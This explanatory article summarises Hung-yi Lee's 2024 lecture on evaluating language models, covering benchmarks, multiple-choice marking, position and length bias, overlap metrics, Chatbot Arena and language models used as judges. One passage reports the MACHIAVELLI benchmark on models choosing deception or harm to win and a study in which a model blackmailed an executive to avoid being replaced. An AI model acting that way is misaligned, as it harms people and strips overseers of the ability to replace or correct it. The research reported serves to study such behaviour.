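# Hung-yi Lee's 2024 lecture on evaluating large language models

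## What is the lecture, and what does it say a language model should be asked?

On 10 May 2024 Hung-yi Lee, a professor of electrical engineering at National Taiwan University, gave a lecture in Mandarin on how to test the abilities of large language models. A large language model is a program, trained on text, that answers by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a symbol, to which the model assigns a probability. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models.

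Lee's *一堂課搞懂生成式人工智慧的原理*, a set of slides from a course he taught in fall 2025, gives the example of asking a model for the highest mountain in Taiwan. The model outputs 玉, adds that character to its input, outputs 山, and then outputs a marker that ends the answer, which is 玉山 (Yushan). It draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so another try may produce "it's Yushan" or "the answer is Yushan". All of these are right, but a computer that checked them character by character against "Yushan" would pass only the first. A good part of the 2024 lecture is about difficulties of this sort.

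### The course

Lee works on speech processing and machine learning, and many people outside his university know him from his YouTube lectures. Tunghai University's listing for a later introductory course, *生成式人工智慧與機器學習導論*, recommends his 2024 series as easy viewing for meals, commutes or exercise. In the lecture, he cites two papers on evaluation that he wrote with Cheng-Han Chiang, both about using language models to mark text.

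The lecture is part of "Introduction to Generative AI" (生成式人工智慧導論), a course Lee taught in spring 2024. According to NTU Highlights' *Unveiling Generative AI*, the university opened the course to engineering and liberal arts students, and some liberal arts departments made it compulsory. Lee assumed no previous AI course, university mathematics or programming, according to his slides for the first class, *生成式人工智慧導論 課程內容說明*. He aimed the course at students who had already played with ChatGPT and wanted to know the principles behind it.

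He also told them where the course came from. After a machine learning class in 2023, someone asked him how to make a computer sort articles into categories. Lee began with the textbook answer, collecting labelled examples and training a classifier. When he asked why the person wanted to know, he learned that a startup needed the service, and he said to forget all that and just use ChatGPT. The story also bears on testing, because a classifier built to sort news needs only a test of news sorting, whereas sorting news is one of an unknown number of things ChatGPT might do.

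The February schedule put the class on evaluation and ethics on 12 April. It slipped by four weeks, and a screenshot in the slides is dated 10 May. It is the twelfth lecture in viewers' notes on the recordings. shawn1251 summarises it in *2024 Hung-yi Lee*, and HackMD's *李宏毅_生成式導論 2024_第11講* covers the eleventh, on how to explain what goes on inside a model. Lee returned to evaluation in National Taiwan University's *有關大型語言模型能力評量* (2025), his slide deck of 3 May 2025, which is mostly about how to test reasoning. His fall 2025 course scheduled another evaluation lecture for 17 October.

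### Two models and one answer key

The 2024 deck is National Taiwan University's *語言模型能力檢定*, roughly "Testing the abilities of language models". It has 36 slides and begins with a diagram in which model A and model B receive the same three inputs and each produce three outputs. The diagram also shows an answer key (標準答案) with three reference answers. The tester compares each model's outputs with the key, and the model with more correct answers scores higher. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that people use to compare models in this way.

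Lee uses the diagram to ask how one decides, from the answer key, whether an output is correct. Thirteen slides later he shows it again with a different question, 要問甚麼, "what should one ask?" The slides in between cover marking, from multiple-choice questions through human voting to using one language model to grade another. The slides on the second question go from general collections of tasks to tests of how models handle long texts, how ruthless they are, and how well they understand other people's beliefs.

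In practice the two questions affect each other. A tester who can only mark short, definite answers tends to ask questions that have such answers, whether or not users care about them. This bears on Lee's examples below, nearly all of which have one right answer that a simple program could check.

In his class of 1 March 2024, Lee had already explained why it is hard to choose questions for a language model. Using National Taiwan University's slides *今日的生成式人工智慧厲害在哪裡*, he compared a specialist with a generalist. The specialist is a system that translates Chinese into English, so the tester only has to find out whether the translation is good. The generalist can translate if the user tells it to, but it can also do many other things. Lee says the generalist is hard to test because users make every imaginable kind of request, and because one kind of request can have completely different good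 solutions. One of his illustrations is an answer from Google's Gemini in which the model laughs more than five hundred times. It is not obvious which ability that answer is evidence about, or what an answer key would look like.

### From GLUE to BIG-bench

Researchers responded to the first difficulty, the variety of requests, by collecting more tasks. Lee shows six papers on one slide, and their dates give a short history of this work.

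The earliest is GLUE, from 2018, a set of nine tasks on English sentences. The tasks, listed in a slide deck from Lee's 2023 course site at National Taiwan University, include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same thing and whether a premise supports a hypothesis. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with longer texts and harder problems, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. According to the SuperGLUE paper, it was created because models had passed non-expert humans on GLUE about a year after GLUE appeared. Models had done the same on SuperGLUE by early 2021, and both benchmarks are now of historical interest.

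These were tests for specialists in one respect, because researchers usually trained a copy of a model on each task's own examples before testing it on that task. The next papers on Lee's slide changed this. CrossFit (2021) gathered 160 tasks and measured whether training on some of them helped a model learn others from a handful of examples. FLAN, from Google the same year, rewrote some 60 datasets as plain instructions, trained a model on most types of task and tested it on the types held back. Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) did something similar with 1,616 tasks. A high score on a held-back task is better evidence of general ability than a high score on a task the model was trained on, since users usually make requests that nobody prepared the model for. The evidence is still limited because the held-back tasks come from the same researchers' idea of what a task is.

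On this point, the 2023 deck notes that datasets "represent our expectation, interests, and understanding" of the models. I think this remark deserves more weight than its place in a list suggests.

BIG-bench, the last project in this series, from 2022, dealt with it by letting more people set the questions. Google invited anyone to contribute a task, and Lee's slide lists 444 authors at 132 institutions. They wrote more than 200 tasks, some of them very odd.

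Lee picks three tasks. In the first, the model sees a row of emoji and has to name the film. The BIG-bench paper prints the answers that one family of models gave for emoji of a girl followed by three fish. Several of the smaller models answered "the emoji movie", and the largest, with 128 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered "finding nemo". In the second task, the model reads the moves of a chess game and has to find the move that gives immediate checkmate. The models of 2022 almost never found it, though the larger ones proposed legal moves more often.

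The third task is to read a word drawn in ASCII characters, the letters and punctuation marks on a keyboard. The word on Lee's slide is BENCH. People can read it immediately because they see all the lines together. A language model receives the drawing as one long string of tokens, line after line, so it has to work out which slash in the first line sits above which bar in the second, a difficulty that has little to do with intelligence in the everyday sense.

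The three tasks are unlike anything most users ask for. They are useful because they test combinations of knowledge and skill that few people would have thought to train for, and because a tester can mark the answers unambiguously. Later, the best models came close to full marks on many tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the tasks that earlier models had failed, so researchers at Google DeepMind published BIG-Bench Extra Hard in February 2025.

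### A needle in a haystack

Lee then turns from collections of tasks to tests of a single ability, starting with reading long texts. By late 2023, companies were selling models that accepted the equivalent of a long book at once. A model that accepts a book may still fail to use what is on page 300, and Greg Kamradt, a developer, devised a simple way to check.

Kamradt used a string of essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack, a long text unrelated to the question. He inserted one sentence, the needle, which recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. He then gave the model the whole text, asked it for the best thing to do in San Francisco, and scored the answer by whether it matched the needle. He repeated this with the needle at different depths, from the top of the text to the bottom, and ran through all the depths again for each text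 length. The results form a grid with text length along one side and the needle's position along the other, and the colour of each cell shows the score.

The grid matters because a tester would learn very little from one trial. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, found the needle reliably in shorter texts but began to miss it beyond about 73,000 tokens, mainly when it lay between 7% and 50% of the way down. The model did not miss needles at the very start, so a tester who hid them only there would have concluded that it read long texts perfectly.

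Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model released the same month, did badly on Kamradt's test, and Lee's next slide links to the company's reply. In *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (December 2023), Anthropic argued that the model could find the sentence but tended not to base an answer on a single line that looked out of place. Its engineers began the model's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and let the model continue from there. This one change raised the score from 27% to 98%.

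Anthropic had an obvious interest in that explanation, but the experiment supports it. The model, the haystack and the needle stayed the same, so the 71-point gap cannot have come from an inability to find the sentence. With the opening words supplied, the model no longer had to decide whether to answer and only had to copy out a line. The 27% was a score for the model together with a particular prompt, and it would have been badly wrong to read it as a measure of the model's memory. The same mistake is possible in many tests that don't involve long texts.

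The task behind the 98% score is easy. The question and the needle share most of their words, so a word processor's search function could find the match. Later tests make the needle harder to recognise. NoLiMa, a benchmark from February 2025, uses needles that share almost no words with the question, so the model has to work out how the two are connected. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. In OpenAI's version of a test called MRCR, from April 2025, the haystack is a long conversation with up to eight near-identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the answer to a specified one. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens on the version with eight such requests, up from 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its model from the previous September.

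### Will a model do anything to win?

After the questions about a model's abilities, Lee turns to its behavior and asks whether a language model will stop at nothing to reach its goal (語言模型會不會為達目的不擇手段). The test is the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark consists of 134 text adventure games written by humans. In each scene, the model reads a passage and chooses one of the available actions, and it earns points for reaching the game's goals. The researchers had labelled more than half a million scenes beforehand for deception, physical harm, the pursuit of power and similar behaviour. They used GPT-4 for most of the labelling, after checking that its labels were better than those of human annotators they had hired. Each run of a game is scored on both the points the model won and the harm it did along the way. The researchers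 compared the harm score with that of a player choosing at random.

Pan and colleagues found some tension between scoring points and behaving morally. Players they trained only to collect points tended to behave worse. Language models instructed to act morally did less harm but usually scored fewer points. Certain methods improved both behavior and scores.

It is harder to judge from this how models behave outside a game, because a player who lies in an adventure story may simply be playing it well, and human players lie all the time. Later tests put models in settings closer to office work. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. When Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive meant to replace it and was having an affair, it resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. That scenario was also artificial,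 and the researchers had removed most of the less harmful options. But both tests rightly score the means separately from the result, because Lee is asking how a model reaches its goal, and an answer key that records only whether it succeeded would not capture that.

The last ability Lee discusses is theory of mind, the capacity to work out what someone else believes. This leads him to suspect that the test was already in the models' training data.

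### Price, speed and safety

Near the end of the deck, Lee turns from ability to two other criteria for choosing a model, price and speed. He points to Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models on both. Since May 2024, some scores have become hard to interpret without this information, because newer models can use more computation on a question to get a better answer. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles that Lee took up in his 2025 lecture, shows how much the price of similar scores can differ. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, estimated that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% in December 2024 at around $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle.

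On the final slide, Lee says that everything up to this point has measured performance, and that one also has to consider safety. He names models that make things up, can be tricked, show bias or plagiarise. He covered the subject in a separate deck the same day, National Taiwan University's *大型語言模型的各種安全性議題*. In one example from it, a tester looks for bias by giving a model the sentence "my boyfriend ignores me", then the same sentence with "girlfriend", and scoring the tone of the two replies. If the model condemns the boyfriend but not the girlfriend, the gap between the scores is evidence of bias. The basic test doesn't work here because there is no answer key, and either reply might seem acceptable on its own. Lee also describes a harsher version, in which a second language model learns by trial and error to write inputs that make the gap as wide as possible.

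## How can a model's answer be marked against an answer key?

In National Taiwan University's slides, Lee writes that even multiple choice has problems. It looks safe because the tester only has to compare one letter with another, and two slides earlier Lee remarks that there surely can't be a problem with it (考選擇題總不會有問題吧).

Lee's example is MMLU, a test introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, each with four options labelled A to D. The researchers chose multiple choice because free text is hard to mark. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, scored 43.9%, and non-specialists hired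 online scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated, partly by guesswork, that experts would score about 89.8%.

### "The answer is b"

Suppose B is correct. Lee shows three outputs a model might give: "B", "答案是 b" ("the answer is b"), and "根據計算，我認為是 1" ("according to my calculation, I think it is 1"). As with Yushan, a program that looks for an exact match marks only the first as correct. It could ignore capitals and search for an option letter, but an output such as "it can't be A, so it must be B" contains two. The third output contains no option letter, and it is right only if option B reads 1.

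Any rule that accepts a right answer that would otherwise be marked wrong may also accept a wrong answer. Some researchers have used another language model instead. *xFinder* (2024) describes one built to extract the final answer from the tested model's response.

Lee also shows a simpler remedy: telling the model to output only the option. He cautions that generative AI can say anything. The instruction makes marking easier, but the test then also measures how well the model follows instructions. A model that knows the chemistry fails if it writes "B, because the reaction releases heat", even though a model that guesses and writes only "B" gets the point.

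Asking for only a letter can also keep a model from working through the problem in writing. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, 1,140 MMLU questions. It scored 81.8% when it answered directly and 89.1% when told to reason first. Models that reason before the visible answer seem to avoid both problems. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight such models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% when given just the question and 98.6% when told to reply with only the letter.

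### Reading the probabilities

A tester can also ignore the model's text and use its probabilities for the next token. The tester ends the prompt with "Answer:", compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 this way. The method always yields a letter, so the tester doesn't have to extract one from the text.

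Lee then asks what to do when the likeliest token isn't a letter. The numbers here are invented, and B is again correct.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.10 |
| B | 0.25 |
| C | 0.08 |
| D | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.40 |

Lee says this could be marked right because B has the highest score of the four letters, or wrong because the model would obviously have answered "3". The first rule ignores more than half of the probability, including the answer a user would see most often. Both rules can also misjudge the answer because they don't take into account what "3" refers to. If option B reads 3, the second rule rejects a correct answer given in an unexpected form, and if option D reads 3, the first rule gives a point for a mistake.

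For a chatbot, the second rule is closer to what people get. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two approaches on models trained to follow instructions, and found that the first token's probabilities were a very poor guide to the answers the models went on to write. A chatbot often starts with "The" or "Sure", so the probabilities of the four letters at that point describe replies that open with a letter, which it would rarely give.

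Lee's slide links to a case where the choice of method mattered a lot. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran a public ranking, and users noticed that Meta's model LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face describes how its staff put the same questions through three different programs.

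| What the program marks | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest of the four letters (original MMLU code) | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| The letter the model outputs (Stanford's HELM) | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| The likeliest full option, letter and text (EleutherAI's Harness, January 2023) | 48.8% | 52.7% |

LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points under the third method and fell behind Falcon-40B, which it had beaten under the other two. The first two rows correspond to Lee's two rules, and LLaMA-65B's scores hardly differ between them. Cases like his "3" were probably rare, because all three programs normally put five solved examples before each question, which showed that a letter was expected. The 15-point drop comes from scoring the whole option, whose probability depends on every token of its text.

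The prompts also differed slightly between programs, so not every small gap comes from the marking. An MMLU score given without details of the prompt and marking method can't be compared with one from another source. Nine days before Lee's lecture, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) made the same complaint about developers who reported scores from non-standard prompts.

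### Moving every right answer to A

Even after the tester has settled how to read the letter, the model may show position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its place or its label. Lee's next slide illustrates this by moving all the correct options to A and giving the model the line "I like to guess A" (我喜歡猜 A).

The experiment comes from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They studied 20 models on three benchmarks. On MMLU, they reordered the options so that the correct one was always at A, ran the whole test, and then did the same for B, C and D. The questions and the wording of the options stayed the same, and the models saw no solved examples. These are three of the results, in per cent correct:

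| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B (instruct) | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

When every correct answer is moved to option A, LLaMA-30B scores higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-3.5 Turbo leads by 14 points with the options in their original order. The preferred letter also differs between models, so no single arrangement is neutral for all of them.

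Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and picks A on everything else. Its score is 40% plus 60% times the share of the unknown questions whose answer is A. If the answers to those questions are spread evenly, it scores 40% + 15% = 55%. If they are all A, it scores 100%, and if they are all D, it scores 40%. A model that knew the same 40% and guessed at random would also average 55% on the evenly spread test. An even spread therefore gives a model that always picks A no advantage over random guessing on average, but it also hides the habit from anyone who looks only at the total.

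The cause of the bias is harder to find because option A always comes first, so the bias could come from either the letter or the position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the labels, so that the first option might be called B or D, and the imbalance in GPT-3.5 Turbo barely changed. When they removed the labels and asked for the text of the option, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 5.5 points to 1.0. The letter was therefore the main cause for this model. LLaMA-30B kept a pronounced bias even without labels, so position matters for some models too.

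Their proposed correction, PriDe, treats the probability of a letter as a product of two things, the model's liking for that letter and its belief in the option behind it:

P(letter observed) ∝ P(letter preferred) × P(option believed)

A tester can correct for a model's preference for certain letters without using the answer key. For a small share of the questions, say 5%, the tester rotates the options until each has appeared once under each letter. Averaging the logarithms of a letter's probabilities over these rotations cancels the effect of the options' content and leaves the model's preference for the letter. On the remaining questions, the tester divides each letter's probability by the preference for that letter. If a model's preference is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each other letter, and on some question it gives A 0.45 and B 0.35, the corrected values are 1.125 for A and 1.75 for B,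 so the answer becomes B.

The correction does less than it seems to, however. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and counted how often a model's chosen option changes when the options rotate. In the invented case above, that happens on 60% of questions, since "A" means a different option each time. Corrections like PriDe made models choose the letters more evenly but removed almost none of these changes. Asking each question a second time with the options reversed, and combining the probabilities, removed about a third, partly because models settled on the same wrong option both times.

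### Do current models still care about the order?

Because the models in the 2023 experiment are long obsolete, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated it in October 2026 with newer ones. When GPT-5.2 answered without extended reasoning, the gap between its best and worst position on MMLU was 3.6 points. It had been 27 points for LLaMA-30B. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 8.1 points, which fell to 1.5 when it was prompted to think step by step. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

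On the Chinese version of the questions, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points, even with the instruction to think step by step, while DeepSeek-V4's was 2.2. Testers can't assume that a reassuring result in English will hold in Chinese.

A small gap in total accuracy can also hide many changed answers. Hanna and Feng rotated the options and found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was almost equally accurate at all four positions, but it changed its choice on 22.5% of the questions. GPT-4.1 mini did so on 20.3%. The changes largely cancelled out in the totals. This may not matter much to someone ranking models, but it does to anyone who relies on a single answer.

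The effect nearly disappears in the strongest models, and Ku found that shuffling the options made no meaningful difference to the law test scores. This is partly a mathematical limit. Ok and colleagues show that with four options, the share of questions on which a model's choice changes can't exceed four times its error rate, so a model that is right 99% of the time can change its choice on at most 4% of them. An experiment by Tamba, summarised in *Bits or permutations?* (2026), detected position bias only in models with roughly 60% to 95% accuracy. Stable scores on an easy test are therefore poor evidence that a model ignores the order. On medical questions, *Medmarks* (2026) found that reordering could still cause frontier models to make mistakes, and Grok 4's scores on one of the tests varied more with the order than with repeated sampling. Language models used as judges to compare two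 answers can have a similar bias.

### Two words for humor

An answer key is less reliable for marking translations and summaries. Lee points out that an output that differs from the reference is not necessarily wrong (和標準答案不同並不代表是錯的), since there are many good ways to translate a sentence or summarise an article.

The traditional solution is an overlap metric, a score that counts the wording an output shares with a reference text. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced for translation in 2002, takes the single words in the output, then the runs of two, three and four words, and works out what fraction of each also occurs in the reference. It combines the four fractions like this:

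BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The penalty lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference, because otherwise a model could score well by outputting only a few safe words. ROUGE, from 2004, is a family of scores for summaries. Its basic versions work in the other direction, measuring how much of the reference's wording appears in the output.

Lee notes that both compare the literal wording, and gives the English word "humor" as an example. Two good Chinese translations, 幽默 and 詼諧, have no characters in common, so if the reference has one and the model outputs the other, the overlap is zero. Lee asks whether the model's answer should count as completely wrong.

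In a whole sentence, counting shared characters can even score a wrong translation above a right one. In an invented example, the reference is 他很幽默 ("he is very humorous"). The output 他很詼諧 means the same but contains only two of the reference's four characters, while 他不幽默 ("he is not humorous") contains three. The simplest version of ROUGE therefore gives the right translation 50% and the wrong one 75%. Basic BLEU gives both zero, because it multiplies the scores for matching runs of different lengths, and neither output shares a run of three characters with the reference.

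BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where chance mismatches between synonyms partly average out, and a tester can supply several references. But a model that consistently prefers good wording the references lack will still lose points, even on a larger test set.

### Taking the options away

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the answer key but dropping the options and the word counting. The model sees only the question and answers freely. A second language model then receives the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. It should handle "the answer is 1", or 詼諧 where the key has 幽默.

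They also complained that multiple-choice options reveal too much about the answer. They trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It got 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. A model that also sees the question may not use such shortcuts, but a tester can't tell from the score whether it does.

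The researchers measured each method's agreement with trusted marking on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On hard mathematics problems, multiple choice reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems the model couldn't solve without seeing the options. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a very small model as the matcher. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, good matchers agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The tested models also ranked differently under answer matching than under multiple choice.

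Removing the options also makes old tests harder, which is useful because MMLU scores have little room to rise. GPT-4.1 mini reached 89.1% with reasoning, close to the 2020 estimate for experts. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gave saturation as a reason for replacing the tests in its ranking, including MMLU. On MMLU-Pro, the leading models have passed 87%, according to VentureBeat's report on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points when Chandak and colleagues removed the options, and the best model they tested got about 60%.

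The method doesn't work for many multiple-choice questions, because they make no sense without their options ("which of the following..."). Restricting the two benchmarks to questions with one specific answer removed more than half of their questions. The researchers didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving several answers at once. They exclude translation and summarising because a matcher can recognise a correct answer written another way, but can't measure how good a summary is when the key holds only one of many good ones.

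## Can people or other language models do the marking?

When a question has many good answers, someone has to read the outputs and judge them. In the 2024 National Taiwan University slides, Lee first suggests that people may be the most accurate judges (也許還是人來評比最準), then that a strong language model might do the job instead.

His example of human judging is Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers at UC Berkeley started in 2023. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of the answers or calls a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the models were still anonymous. Nobody has to write an answer key, and the requests change as people find new uses for the models. But voters decide what counts as good, and someone who asks a question because they don't know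 the answer may well miss a mistake in a model's response.

### From votes to ratings

The simplest ranking would use the share of votes each model wins, but a model that mostly met weak opponents would then look strong. The first version of the site avoided this with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that model A should win against model B:

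expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. If they are equal, A's expected score is 50%. If A is 100 points ahead, its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, and with a lead of 400 points it is about 91%. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave the expected scores the same, because they depend only on the differences. A high rating means people prefer a model to its rivals, but all of them could still be bad at something.

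Elo ratings change after every game, which suits chess players, who get better or worse over time. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so the site switched to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that uses the same curve as Elo but finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method can also compare models that have never been matched against each other. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C about 76% of the time. This assumes one number can describe a model's strength, which is doubtful if A is better at poems and C is better at code.

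### A language model as the judge

Collecting thousands of votes is too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to test every small change to a model. The alternative is LLM-as-judge, in which one language model marks or compares the outputs of others. Lee's slides show two forms. In one, as in answer matching, the judge decides whether an output is correct by checking it against the reference answer. In the other, the judge receives the question and two models' outputs and chooses the better output, as a visitor to Chatbot Arena would.

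The two papers by Cheng-Han Chiang and Lee that the slide cites use a third form, in which the judge scores a text from 1 to 5 without any reference answer. For the first, Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, collected 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They paid three English teachers to rate the stories for grammar, cohesion, enjoyment and relevance to the writing prompt, and gave four language models the same instructions. These are the average ratings for enjoyment from the teachers and three of the models:

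| Judge | Stories by people | Stories by GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| English teachers | 3.78 | 2.59 |
| ChatGPT | 2.44 | 1.59 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.99 | 3.84 |
| text-curie-001 | 2.85 | 2.86 |

The two strongest models, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, rated the human stories higher on all four qualities, as the teachers did. The weaker models didn't clearly rate either set higher. But the gap between the two sets was much smaller in text-davinci-003's ratings than in the teachers', and its ratings of individual stories often differed from theirs. The correlation between its ratings and theirs ranged from 0.12 for grammar to 0.43 for relevance, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The teachers didn't agree closely with each other about grammar either. The study is therefore good evidence that a strong model can tell which of two large sets of stories is better, but much weaker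 evidence that it can grade a single story.

In a second task, the judges rated news headlines in which one of three programs had replaced words with synonyms to fool a text classifier. ChatGPT gave higher scores than the teachers did, but it also rated the altered headlines as far less fluent than the originals, and its ratings matched the teachers' on which program did the least damage. Paying one teacher to rate 200 stories cost $140, while text-davinci-003 did the same work for less than $5.

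The second paper, *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), is about how to ask for the rating. Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT rate summaries and chatbot replies that people had already rated. When it could output only a number, its ratings of the summaries' coherence had a correlation of 0.34 with the human ratings. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relation.) The correlation rose to 0.56 when ChatGPT had to explain its rating afterwards, and to 0.64 when it had to analyse the summary first.

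Analysing first might help because the model can use its own analysis when it produces the number. The benefit of explaining afterwards is harder to account for, because the rating comes before the explanation and can't depend on it. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easier to justify. They tested only ChatGPT, on two datasets, but the improvement held when they changed the wording of the instructions and the randomness of the output.

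### Which answers do judges favour?

Lee asks whether language models are biased towards certain kinds of answer (大型語言模型本身會不會偏袒特定類型的答案). They are. For example, his own first study had already found that ChatGPT tended to give violent or impolite stories low ratings for enjoyment.

The team behind Chatbot Arena looked for such biases more systematically. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023; not the researchers with the same surnames mentioned above) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with follow-ups. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers.

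When GPT-4 compared the same pairs, it agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Including these cases lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. Agreement was close to 100% when the two models were very unequal and about 70% when they were well matched, where reliable judgments matter most for a ranking.

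Zheng and colleagues tested for three biases:

- **Position.** The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked a judge to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of the pairs, and most of its inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude v1 was consistent on only 24%. The answers were very similar, so this was a hard test. A tester can reduce the problem by asking in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins twice.
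- **Length.** They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.
- **Self-preference.** GPT-4's own answers had a win rate about 10% higher when it was the judge than when people were, and for Claude v1 the figure was 25%. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers thought they had too little data to settle the question.

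They also found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, including answers to problems it could solve itself. When it first solved the problem separately and was then given its own solution as a reference, it accepted wrong answers in only 3. This is a good reason to prefer Lee's first form of judging whenever a reference answer exists.

Length became a bigger problem once developers started competing on judges' scores. AlpacaEval, which Lee shows next, has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a fixed set of its own, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer again, either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its concise answers beat its ordinary ones 22.9% of the time, and its detailed answers beat them 64.3%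 of the time.

Their correction is a regression with three parts:

P(model wins) = logistic(model + length difference + difficulty of the instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. After fitting the formula to the judge's past decisions, the researchers set the length part to zero to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. GPT-4 Turbo's scores then ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models in common, the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

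Lee's other example is Arena-Hard. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes it as a set of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Like AlpacaEval, it is meant to predict human votes, which isn't the same as recognising correct answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, Arena-Hard's method picked the right one 56.6% of the time, not much better than chance.

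Judges have improved since then, at least when they have a reference answer. The best evidence is Chandak and colleagues' 2025 work on answer matching. Without a reference, the way the tester asks still matters. ihower, a Taiwanese developer who keeps public notes on the subject, summarises 2026 work that found judges agree better with people when they answer 7 to 20 separate yes-or-no questions than when they give one score from 1 to 5. Bias remains an active research problem, and *FairJudge* (2026) proposes another judge designed to be less biased and more consistent.

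### Grading 1,028 students

Lee was also using a language model to mark his own students' work. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes his course of 1,028 students, in which GPT-4 Turbo graded six of the ten assignments. For an essay, the model received a list of criteria, analysed the essay, and ended with a score in a set format that a program could extract. Students could run the grader themselves about 80 times per assignment for free and hand in whichever result they liked best.

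In an end-of-semester survey, about 75% of the students found this kind of grading acceptable if they had free access to the grader. About two thirds objected if they would have to pay to use it, and more than half objected if the teachers ran the grader and nobody could dispute the score. The students had known before enrolling that AI would grade them, so other classes might be less tolerant.

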